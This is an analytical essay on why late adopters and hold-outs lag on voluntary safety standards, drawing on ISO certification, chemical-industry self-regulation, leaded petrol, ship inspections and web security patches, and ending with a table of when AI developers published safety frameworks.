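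The estimate that every household buys should not be taken literally either, because with *a* = 0.050, half of them would still not have bought the juice after 100,000 years. A gamma mixture with a very small *a* contains many buyers so slow that they are effectively never-adopters. The choice between the models matters for forecasts over a year or a decade, because one predicts that a few new buyers will keep appearing and the other predicts that purchases will soon stop.

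Cure models face the same problem when a study is short. To estimate the cured share, meaning the share of cases that will never have the event, researchers have to watch for longer than the slowest of the other cases takes. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues write that if researchers stop sooner, the two kinds of case are "observationally indistinguishable". *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) explains that short studies tend to overestimate the cured share because they count some slow cases as cured.

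When the tail is heavy, no study is long enough to catch every slow case, so a researcher has to accept missing some. One convention in cancer research is to wait until fewer than 10% of the patients expected to die of the disease are still alive. For the two populations with a median wait of one year, an equivalent rule would require 3.3 years of observation if everyone had the same rate and nine years if the rates were mixed. The researcher therefore needs to know the shape of the tail to decide how long to observe, even though the study was meant to reveal that shape.

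A flat stretch at the end of the curve is helpful but not conclusive evidence. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show data from a leukaemia trial that ran for about seven years and recorded no events for more than a year before it ended. When they cut the data off at one year, the flat stretch disappeared. But Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that if the tail is long, a curve can appear to level off before it reaches its lowest level.

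Statistical checks can catch some premature conclusions. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe one that divides the estimated share of slow cases still waiting by the share of the whole population still waiting. A result below 0.05 is taken as a sign that the observation period was long enough. For the juice data at week 24, the ratio is about 0.22 (also calculated here), which would have been a warning against trusting the 91.5%. The check still depends on the fitted model having the right kind of tail. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) offers a correction for studies that end too early, but it assumes that the slow cases have a heavy tail.

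Evidence from outside the curve is usually more useful. The first step in the tutorial by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, before fitting any model, is to ask clinical experts whether late relapses are plausible. The equivalent for firms is to find out why the hold-outs have not adopted the standard. A firm that has hired staff to write a policy is probably slow, while one that considers the standard irrelevant to its business may never adopt it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than spending, since a firm can announce a plan without spending anything.

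If the hold-outs have the least to gain and the cost of adopting has stopped falling, thresholds are a likely explanation, and more time will not help. If the hold-outs resemble the firms that adopted early, chance or slow decision-making is more plausible. A sudden fall in cost is especially informative, because firms waiting at a threshold should adopt together, while firms that each have a small, constant chance of adopting would continue to do so one at a time.

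Counting closed firms as non-adopters can also exaggerate the plateau in adoption. In the invented population of 20 firms, three had not adopted by the end of year 8. If two of those three had closed, 17 of the 18 surviving firms would have adopted, which is 94% instead of 85%. Excluding closed firms can mislead too, because if reluctant firms are more likely to fail, the survivors will make the original population look more willing to adopt than it was.

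Finally, a firm's record on other standards can help show whether it is late because of a low adoption rate or bad luck. If every firm had a 50% chance of adopting a given standard each year, one in eight would still be without it after three years. If each firm's decisions were also independent, only one in 512 would be that late on each of three standards. AI developers face several safety norms at once, so they can build up such a record, although a single company's decisions are unlikely to be fully independent.

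## What happens when voluntary safety standards reach reluctant firms?

Much of the benefit of a safety standard goes to neighbours, customers and strangers rather than to the firm that pays for it, so the most reluctant firms may never adopt it, even as its cost falls.

### Private cost and shared benefit

Suppose full compliance with a safety standard costs a chemical company $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. The company would have borne only $1 million of that harm, in repairs and lawsuits. Compliance leaves society as a whole $8 million better off and the company $1 million worse off. The company would readily buy a machine that cost $2 million and saved it $10 million.

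Reputation gives firms some reason to comply, but the firms in an industry partly share a reputation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Nash, who examined the environmental codes of U.S. trade associations, notes that firms can also enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership without joining. The last hold-outs may therefore have less reason to adopt than the first adopters did, because other firms have already improved the industry's reputation. In the contagion models, by contrast, each new adopter makes the remaining firms more likely to follow.

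A firm can also adopt a standard in name only. In the simplified model below, *L* is the value of the good reputation that adoption brings, *c* is the cost of signing up and doing the paperwork, *C* is the cost of full compliance, and *r* is the firm's share of the harm prevented. The example sets *L* at $0.5 million and *c* at $0.1 million.

| Choice | Gain to the company | In the example |
|---|---|---|
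| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt in name only | *L* − *c* | $0.4 million |
| Adopt in full | *L* + *r* − *C* | −$0.5 million |

Since *L* appears in both of the last two rows, it doesn't affect the choice between them. Full adoption beats symbolic adoption only if *r* is greater than *C* − *c*. A more prestigious standard therefore attracts more firms without giving them any extra reason to comply.

That changes if outsiders can tell the two kinds of adopter apart. If a symbolic adopter is exposed with probability *d* and then loses *L*, the condition for full adoption becomes *r* + *dL* > *C* − *c*. With a reputation worth $2 million and a 50% chance of exposure, full adoption would be worth $1 million to the company and symbolic adoption $0.9 million.

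### ISO certificates

The most widely counted voluntary standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 series, covers how a firm manages quality, and ISO 14001 covers how it manages its effects on the environment. An outside body checks the firm's management system and issues a certificate, which the firm must renew every three years. Certification can bring a firm customers, so the firm gains more from it than from adopting many safety standards.

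By the end of 2010, firms in 178 countries held at least 1,109,905 ISO 9001 certificates, nearly three times as many as in 2000, according to *Benefits of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 standards*. Marimon Viadiu, Casadesús Fa and Heras Saizarbitoria (2006) found in *ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 standards* that both series had spread along very similar logistic curves.

Customers seem to have driven part of this growth. European firms were the first to seek ISO 9000 certificates in large numbers, and they then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to get them. Corbett (2006) tested this account in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found the data consistent with it.

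Research on ISO 14001, an environmental standard, has mostly compared countries. Corbett and Kirsch (2001) interviewed professionals about what might explain national differences, then tested the suggested explanations with regressions. Zaher and Setyaningsih (2024) report in *ISO 14000 as a driver of sustainability* that the study found a country's certificate count depended on its exports, its ISO 9000 certificates, and the combination of its environmental attitudes and economic development. Corbett and Kirsch concluded that many of the influences on the standard were unrelated to the environment.

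Zaher and Setyaningsih repeated the analysis with 2022 data for the same 63 countries. Without ISO 9000 in the analysis, the best predictors were environmental treaties, industry's share of the economy and income per person. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2023) found substantial publication bias in studies of export-led adoption, so the role of exports is less certain than it would appear from the number of studies. National totals cannot show which firms within a country adopt last.

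The number of certificates can fall, which a logistic growth curve cannot represent. *A proposal of a new paradigm for national quality certification systems* (Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues, 2011) reports that the number of certified companies had been falling for five or six years in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark while it grew rapidly in China and India. A second paper titled *ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 standards* (Marimon Viadiu, Heras and Casadesús, 2009) notes that earlier forecasting models had not included any country in clear decline.

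Some firms drop a standard even where the total number of certified firms is rising. Each year about 330,000 firms must decide whether to renew an ISO 9001 certificate, and about 60,000 of them, or 18%, lose it, according to *Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal* (2021), which uses ISO data from 2015. If 18% of a group dropped out at every renewal, only 55% would still be certified after three renewals, or nine years. A country's total therefore reflects both late adopters joining and earlier adopters leaving, and a flat total could hide a lot of both.

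The totals also depend on which certification bodies supply data. ISO counted 916,842 valid ISO 9001 certificates in its 2020 survey. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 837,978 for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024. This 76% rise in one year probably reflects a change in coverage more than new adoption.

Franceschini and colleagues list paperwork and the lack of apparent advantages for firms that already had a strong quality culture among the possible reasons for the decline. Some firms without a certificate may therefore manage quality well, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of bad practice.

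### Responsible Care

The U.S. chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to AI safety commitments, because an industry with a safety problem wrote its own rules. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

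The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A member company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could choose its own target. It assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the main study, King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

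King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a plant of the same size and industry would normally emit that year. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a large plant did not score badly merely because of its size.

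The founding members tended to be large and well known, to specialise in chemicals and to work in the more polluting parts of the industry. Their plants also polluted more than similar plants at other firms. This fits the idea that firms join partly for protection, since heavy polluters have more to fear from lawsuits and campaigners.

Membership did not make firms improve faster. In a comparison of all firms from 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test is more informative about late adopters because it draws only on firms that joined or left during those years.

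Membership grew from 130 to 160 firms by 1996. King and Lenox found little evidence that the later entrants differed from the founders. Firms in both groups were large and polluted more than their peers. Being well known predicted founding membership but did not significantly predict later entry. The founders did not improve faster than non-members, which they should have done if early adoption were substantive and late adoption symbolic.

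After 1989, non-members' average annual cut in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. Anyone who used membership to measure safety would have missed this improvement.

The study's models explain only about 5 to 7% of the variation in yearly improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The data cover only pollution, but the codes also dealt with accidents, transport and workers' safety. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

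### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

The best-known evidence that late joiners do less comes from Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement between the U.S. Department of Energy and the electricity industry, which hoped to avoid regulation. Between 1995 and 2000, participating utilities set their own greenhouse gas targets and reported on them each year. They faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

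Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 investor-owned utilities that could join a voluntary environmental agreement. At the opening ceremony in March 1995, 62 signed. Another 21 signed later, and 49 never did. The early joiners tended to be prominent members of the trade association, in states whose representatives in Congress voted for environmental laws. They had also invested more in controlling air pollution. The late joiners had invested less in it than either the early joiners or the utilities that never joined.

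Utilities that pollute less may be more likely to join, so a simple comparison of participants and non-participants would mislead. To account for this, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated each utility's chance of joining early, joining late or staying out, then tested whether those chances predicted carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000. A higher chance of joining early predicted significantly lower emissions, but a higher chance of joining late did not. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants.

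Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated in substance and late joiners only symbolically. The evidence about late joiners is thin. There were 21 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for their difference from non-participants (calculated here from the published standard error) runs from 0.24 tons per megawatt-hour lower to 0.63 higher. The average was 0.93, so the data are consistent with either a substantial benefit from joining late or none.

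The first half has a further problem, because the regression uses each year's emissions level without subtracting what the utility emitted before the programme. Early joiners could therefore look successful because they were already cleaner in ways the model did not capture. The size of the effect is also unclear. In the paper's worked example, a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a cut of 70%, but the paper calls this a relative decrease of 14.1%.

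"Late" also has a narrow meaning here. Several of the late agreements date from the end of 1995, only months after the ceremony, and the last from 1998. Unlike the late joiners, the early joiners had helped to negotiate the programme. Their better record may owe more to helping write the rules than to signing first, and firms that join an established standard don't have the chance to help write it.

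### Early for gain, late for legitimacy?

Sociologists have a general explanation for symbolic adoption by latecomers. The first organisations to take up a practice do so because it solves a problem they have. Once the practice is common, others take it up because respectable organisations are expected to have it. Those that want only to look respectable can adopt the practice formally without changing how they work.

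Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker proposed this in 1983 after studying how U.S. cities adopted civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. A city's characteristics helped predict adoption in the early years but not later, and they inferred that later cities were copying an accepted form of government. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite two studies with similar conclusions. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) found that hospitals that adopted total quality management early wanted efficiency, while later adopters wanted legitimacy. Naveh, Marcus and Moon (2004) found that the first firms to adopt ISO 9000 outperformed the second wave, which adopted it under outside pressure.

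The pattern in the cities has another possible explanation. Suppose that adoption rates vary within each of two groups of cities, as in the gamma mixture with *a* = 1, and that every rate in the needier group is twice as high. Needy cities at first adopt at twice the rate of the others, but after three years (with *b* = 1 year for the less needy group), the average rates among cities still waiting are 0.29 and 0.25 a year, so need seems to make little difference. The averages converge because more of the willing cities in the needier group have already adopted, even though no city's motives have changed. A measured characteristic can therefore stop predicting adoption even if no city copies another.

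The studies also disagree about pressure. In the classic account, late adopters conform because they face more pressure than early ones did. In Climate Challenge, the early joiners faced more political pressure, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that the late ones could get away with doing little because few people were watching. If general pressure to conform produces empty adoption, more pressure will produce more empty adoption, but if latecomers do little because nobody checks, checking them should help.

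Late joiners in Climate Challenge may have faced some pressure too. Nine months after the programme began, a non-profit group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Such criticism penalises firms for staying out but not for joining in name only, so in the model above it raises *L* without raising *d*.

Selection makes it hard to tell whether joining late causes firms to do less. Late-joining utilities had spent less on pollution control before the programme existed, so they might have done just as little if they had joined on the first day. In that case, joining late is a sign of reluctance, and getting these firms to join earlier would not change what they do. The joining date would still be useful for prediction, because an observer could expect less from late adopters without knowing why.

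Later adopters can also have advantages. Farmers who adopted hybrid corn late got better seed, and firms that join an existing safety programme can copy methods that others have already tested. Responsible Care held workshops to help members do this. King and Lenox looked for a resulting improvement and found none, but their data can't show whether members had nothing useful to learn or too little reason to apply what they learned.

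### Clinical trial reporting

Late adoption is easier to distinguish from empty adoption when the standard requires specific information. A 2007 U.S. law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register, normally within a year of a trial's main completion date. The law allows fines for sponsors who do not, but regulators had not fined anyone when Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre assessed compliance in *The Lancet* in 2020.

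Of the 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported by the time of the study. About 39% of the trials that missed the deadline had therefore reported late, and more may have done so since, because some had only just become overdue. A late report on the register still has to contain the results, but a company that publishes a safety policy late can leave it vague, so the policy's date and content need separate checks.

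The odds that an industry sponsor complied were about three times those for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside both industry and the U.S. government, even though drug companies can lose money when a trial goes badly. The odds for sponsors running many trials were about 12 times those for sponsors running few. DeVito and colleagues thought that weak enforcement probably explained the poor overall record, but all sponsors faced it, so it does not by itself explain why those running few trials did worse.

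Fixed costs may be part of the reason. A sponsor with hundreds of trials can employ people who know the register and spread their salaries across those trials, whereas a university researcher with one trial has to learn the procedure for a single use. Small farms had the same problem with the mechanical reaper. Simpler forms or a shared reporting office could raise compliance among sponsors with few trials even if the penalties stayed the same, but they would have little effect on a sponsor that wanted to keep its results private.

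## What made the last hold-outs change elsewhere?

Campaigners, inspectors and companies have got many hold-outs to change in petrol refining, shipping and internet security. They used four mechanisms: a deadline with a penalty, a gatekeeper that refuses access to those who do not comply, a safe default in something the hold-outs already use, and direct help with cost or skill.

### Leaded petrol

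In the 1920s refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to give engines more power. Lead from the exhaust harms children's brains and contributes to heart disease. New York City banned the fuel soon after it went on sale, but the ban lasted just over three years, according to the Library of Congress (2022). According to Our World in Data, Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021.

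The early phase-outs of leaded petrol were meant to protect catalytic converters as well as health. From 1975, many new American cars had these devices, which clean exhaust gases but stop working when lead coats them, so refiners had to supply unleaded petrol. The United States completed its phase-out in 1996. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), governments, oil companies and campaigners launched a voluntary partnership to end the use of leaded petrol worldwide. The counts below come from UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), Urban Update's *84 of 86 countries use lead-free petrol* and *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency.

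| Date | Countries still using leaded petrol |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 117 |
| 2009 | 13 |
| January 2011 | 6 |
| March 2019 | 2 (of the 86 the partnership supported) |
| July 2021 | 0 |

About 27% of the remaining countries gave up leaded petrol each year between 2002 and 2009, compared with about 13% between 2011 and 2019 (both rates are calculated here). We would expect this fall if the more willing countries changed first, though six countries are too few to be sure. The journalist Sharon Atieno names Algeria, Iraq, Yemen, Myanmar, North Korea and Afghanistan among the late ones. Most of them had been through war or international sanctions, so their governments may have been less able to change rather than less willing.

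Sub-Saharan Africa phased out leaded petrol fastest. In 2001, representatives of 25 of its countries met in Dakar and declared their support for ending its use by 2005. Almost every country in the region still used leaded petrol at the time of the meeting, and all had stopped by 1 January 2006.

The partnership ran workshops, advised refineries on other ways to raise octane, and published maps showing which countries had not yet changed. In Ghana, public tests found high levels of lead in people's blood. For the 13 countries left in 2009, the partnership's plans included visits by technical experts and money for a refinery upgrade. The lead campaign had cost about $6 million by late 2011, or less than $80,000 for each of the 77 countries it had supported by 2009. Drivers paid one or two cents more per litre.

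It is unclear how much of the change the partnership caused. The EPA evaluators interviewed 41 people, but they assumed the campaign had succeeded and did not test this. China, India and all of Central America had already stopped using leaded petrol by the early 2000s, so many other countries might have followed anyway. The speed of the change in Africa after the Dakar meeting is better evidence that outside help mattered, although that meeting came before the partnership.

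The campaign also had an opponent in Innospec, which was the world's only maker of tetraethyl lead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The U.S. financial regulator, the SEC (2010), alleged that Innospec bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia from 2000 to 2007 to keep selling it, while Indonesia was planning to go unleaded. Innospec also allegedly paid to make sure a rival additive failed a field test. The illicit payments came to about $6.3 million, slightly more than the whole lead campaign had spent by late 2011, and the contracts were worth about $177 million. Innospec settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, but pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its payments in Iraq.

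The same partnership has had less success with sulphur, another pollutant in fuel. In 2005 its members agreed on a limit of 50 parts per million. East African countries adopted that limit for diesel in 2015, but UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* reports that sulphur levels in developing countries can still reach 10,000 parts per million. Refineries can replace lead with another additive, but removing sulphur usually takes expensive equipment. The lead phase-out is also incomplete, since some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

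### Substandard ships

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for enforcing international safety rules on board. The owner can choose a country that has no other connection to the ship. Some of these "flags of convenience" come with low fees and few checks, and an owner who dislikes a stricter regime can register the ship elsewhere.

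Port-state control reduces what an owner saves by registering a ship under a lax flag, because the country a ship visits inspects it whatever its flag. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now includes Canada. Inspectors check safety, pollution prevention and working conditions, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious defects. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region. The Paris MoU (2026) grades flags as white, grey or black according to their ships' inspections and detentions over three years, and ships under poorly graded flags face more frequent inspection.

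The figures below come from the Paris MoU, Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* and Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* (2019).

| Year | Inspections that led to detention | Ships refused access |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.87% | 32 |
| 2018 | 3.15% | 24 |
| 2024 | 4.03% | 15 |
| 2025 | 4.18% | 19 |

After four decades of ship inspections, about one in 24 still ends in detention, and that share was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2017. A ship that passes this year can fail in three years if its owner neglects it, so new hold-outs keep appearing and inspections have to continue. Leaded petrol is different because a country that bans it and closes off the supply has no more to do.

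The detention rate is also a poor measure of how many ships are unsafe. Inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky, so better targeting would raise the rate even if the fleet were improving. No equivalent figure exists for the years before 1982 because there were no coordinated inspections. Shipping Telegraph describes the low number of bans in recent years as a sign of better compliance, but the number would also fall if the worst ships stopped calling at European ports.

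Such ships could go to the neighbouring Black Sea region. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07% there, more than twice the Paris figure, though the two bodies may not calculate their rates in the same way. The difference could mean that strict ports drive bad ships towards lenient ones, or only that the Black Sea has an older fleet.

The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent body in Asia and the Pacific, credits inspection with helping to eliminate substandard shipping. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, its evidence is that casualties have fallen and that the casualty rate correlates strongly with the detention rate. But both rates would also fall if something other than inspection had made ships safer.

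### Old certificates on the web

A website that encrypts its traffic has a certificate, a digital document that lets a browser check that the site is genuine. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate using a hash function, which condenses the certificate into a short code. Researchers worried that with SHA-1, an old hash function, an attacker could forge a certificate with the same code as a real one and then intercept encrypted traffic.

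According to *19.5 percent of HTTPS sites trigger browser warning*, Mozilla, Microsoft and Google had agreed by 2015 that certificate authorities should stop issuing SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should stop trusting existing ones after 1 January 2017. At the time, 19.5% of encrypted sites triggered a warning in Google's Chrome browser.

A few weeks before the second date, the security company Venafi estimated that 35% of websites still used SHA-1. Use had not necessarily risen, because Chrome's early warnings did not cover every SHA-1 certificate. Venafi put the total at about 61 million sites, according to Dark Reading's *As Deadline Looms, 35 Percent of Web Sites Still Rely on SHA-1*. That is 35% of all active websites, including those without certificates, so it is probably far too high. Only 45% of the million most popular sites supported encryption in 2014,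 according to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014). Help Net Security's *Final warning* reports that most of the best-known sites had stopped using SHA-1 by the time of Venafi's estimate.

At the end of January 2017, Chrome stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities and began showing users an error on sites that still used them. These estimates all predate the cut-off, so they show how many sites waited until the last weeks but not how many changed because of it.

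The remaining users of SHA-1 could legitimately keep using it on private networks. InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016) explains that companies could change a Chrome setting to keep using SHA-1 internally. Firefox made a similar exception, according to Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates*.

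The ban on issuing new SHA-1 certificates probably moved many sites off SHA-1 before browsers began rejecting it. Certificates expire, and a site owner who renewed one in 2016 normally received a newer kind without having to know what SHA-1 was. Softpedia reports that most but not all certificate authorities followed the ban.

Browser makers were gentler with sites that had no encryption. DigiCert's *Browser Security Icon Updates and SHA-1 Deprecation* (2017) describes how the same version of Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that collect passwords as "not secure". People could still use those pages. Blocking every unencrypted site would have cut users off from much of the web, and many would presumably have switched browsers.

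### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the makers of OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use for encryption, announced a bug that became known as Heartbleed. It let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and the secret keys that protect its traffic. They released a corrected version the same day.

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Two days later the figure was 11.5%, so between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites had already patched (calculated here). All of the 100 most popular sites had done so. By 4 June the figure was down to 3.1%, but patching had almost stopped after the first two weeks.

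Later counts show how long some systems remained vulnerable to Heartbleed. eTeknix's *Heartbleed Bug Still a Vulnerability on Over 300,000 Servers* reports a 2014 internet scan for vulnerable servers by Robert Graham, a security researcher. SecurityWeek's *Heartbleed Still Affects 200,000 Devices* and Kopriva's *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (2020) give later figures from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

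| Date | Vulnerable systems | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | about 600,000 | Graham |
| May 2014 | about 300,000 | Graham |
| June 2014 | 309,197 | Graham |
| November 2015 | 238,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | 199,594 | Shodan |
| November 2020 | 204,878 | Shodan |

If half of the remaining systems had been patched every month, as in the first month, fewer than ten would have been left after 16 months. The two sets of counts are not directly comparable, and Kopriva warns that Shodan's results are not always current, but the Shodan figures show no decline between 2017 and 2020. In 2014 Graham predicted that the number would fall slowly over the next decade as people replaced old systems, and that thousands would still be vulnerable at the end of it, according to ITPro's *Heartbleed bug still a risk for 300,000 unpatched servers*.

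Many of the systems that stayed vulnerable had nobody looking after them, or nobody who could fix them. On 24 April 2014, 56% of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, and Durumeric and colleagues thought that many of their operators had no way to patch them at the time. In January 2017, more than 70,000 of the vulnerable systems had expired certificates, which suggests neglect. The Austrian security team CERT.at found in *Heartbleed* (2017) that the vulnerable Austrian web addresses were concentrated on a few servers and that many were unused or for sale. Abandoned websites count as hold-outs but may do little harm.

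Some owners patched their sites but did not get a new key and certificate. They needed both because an attacker who had already stolen a site's secret key could still impersonate the site after the patch. Among sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, about 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which gave them no protection.

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on the remaining hold-outs. They left out embedded devices and randomly split the contacts responsible for the other machines into two groups. On 28 April they emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. They emailed the second group on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second. The second group caught up after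 receiving its emails, and both levelled off at around 57%.

The emails clearly made operators act sooner. It is unclear whether they also raised the number who eventually acted, because every group in the experiment eventually received one. Operators counted as having "begun to patch" once they had fixed at least one machine on the list, so the 57% includes operators who left others vulnerable.

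In a follow-up survey, all 17 operators who replied said they had known about Heartbleed before the email. The most common reasons they gave for still having vulnerable machines were that they did not directly control the machines or that their own scans had missed them. These operators were among the most responsive, so others may have had worse reasons.

### What each mechanism needs

These cases are well known partly because they went so well, and anyone who judged enforcement or outreach by such successes would expect too much of it. The UN summit that launched the leaded petrol partnership also launched more than 200 others, and the EPA evaluators describe the petrol partnership as among the most successful. Heartbleed was one of the most publicised bugs ever. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, write that randomised tests of security notices have typically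 found "modest to abysmal" rates of repair.

A deadline works when hold-outs expect a penalty for missing it and can comply in time. The petrol partnership set a global target of 2008 with no penalty, and 13 countries missed it. The African target of 2005 had no penalty either, but governments there had chosen the date themselves and received help. Browser makers could enforce their own deadline, unlike the regulators who never fined sponsors for unreported clinical trials. Even so, many site owners waited until the last weeks. An observer looking at the adoption curve in late 2016 might have thought those owners would never comply.

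A safe default reaches hold-outs only if a supplier can change what they use without waiting for them to decide. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies or cloud providers, contained more than half of the machines vulnerable to Heartbleed. When a few of these companies patched their systems on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted machines on the public internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day. Presumably few of their customers had to do anything. A supplier cannot do this for an old printer that receives no updates.

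Suppliers can also spread a danger this way. OpenSSL came with the faulty feature switched on, although ordinary websites did not need it. Innospec had the power to end leaded petrol everywhere by stopping production, but it also had the most to lose.

Direct help works only if the hold-out is willing to change, or at least does not much mind changing, and the obstacle is small enough for the helper to remove. Replacing lead met both conditions in most countries, but the obstacles to reducing sulphur have more often been too large. For operators who had overlooked some of their machines that were vulnerable to Heartbleed, a list of those machines was enough. The helper also has to reach the right person. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016), which reported another large trial of security notices, concluded that there was no reliable way to contact website owners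 in bulk.

A gatekeeper needs to control a route that every hold-out must use, and to be able to refuse access without doing itself too much harm. Public websites depend on the main browsers, so when the browser makers acted together, site owners had few alternatives. Shipowners, by contrast, can still trade elsewhere if they lose access to Europe.

Çetin and colleagues compared cutting off internet access with sending a simple notice. They studied 1,688 customers of a European internet provider whose home devices attackers could use to flood other people's systems with traffic. As with many safety standards, fixing the problem mostly benefited others. The provider cut some customers off from almost all of the web and showed them a page explaining how to fix their device. It sent others only an email and did nothing about the rest. The groups were close to random because each customer's treatment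 depended largely on the day of the week and the provider's spare capacity.

Among customers whom the provider cut off, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those it only emailed and a little over half of those it left alone. The true rates were probably lower in every group, because some devices counted as fixed had gone offline. The provider could cut off no more than 100 customers at a time, and it used many of those places for more urgent problems. About 16% of the customers it notified were unwilling to change how they used their device.

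Customers could also restore their own connection without fixing anything, unless the provider had already cut them off twice that month. Some of the 11-point advantage over email may therefore have come from a notice that nobody could overlook rather than from the loss of access.

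## When did AI developers publish safety frameworks, and who has not?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 to publish a safety framework, with no outside body to enforce the deadline. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by the end of March 2025, at least six of them in February. None of the other eight published one in the rest of 2025.

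### The adoption dates

The table covers all twenty signatories and two prominent developers that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Adoption lags are measured from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework. For developers without a framework, the table gives the date of the latest evidence. That date is December 2025 for companies that appear only on METR's list, and June 2026 for those in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies.

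| Developer | Seoul signatory | First published framework | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Original | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Original | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Original (as Google) | May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver | Original | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Magic | Later | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Meta | Original | February 2025 | 17 |
| G42 | Original | February 2025 | 17 |
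| Cohere | Original | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | Original | February 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon | Original | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Original | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |
| Nvidia | Later | By March 2025 | 18 at most |
| DeepSeek | No | 3 December 2026 (summary) | 39 |
| IBM | Original | Other document only (December 2025) | – |
| Samsung | Original | Other document only (December 2025) | – |
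| Inflection AI | Original | None (December 2025) | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Original | None (December 2025) | – |
| 01.AI | Later | None (December 2025) | – |
| MiniMax | Later | None (December 2025) | – |
| Mistral AI | Original | None (June 2026) | – |
| Zhipu AI | Original | None (June 2026) | – |
| Alibaba | No | None (June 2026) | – |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a framework. The xAI draft that METR linked to in March 2025 is dated 20 February, nine days after the summit ended. Either xAI narrowly missed the deadline, or it met the deadline with an earlier draft and revised it within days. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, so counting only final versions would add six months to xAI's lag.

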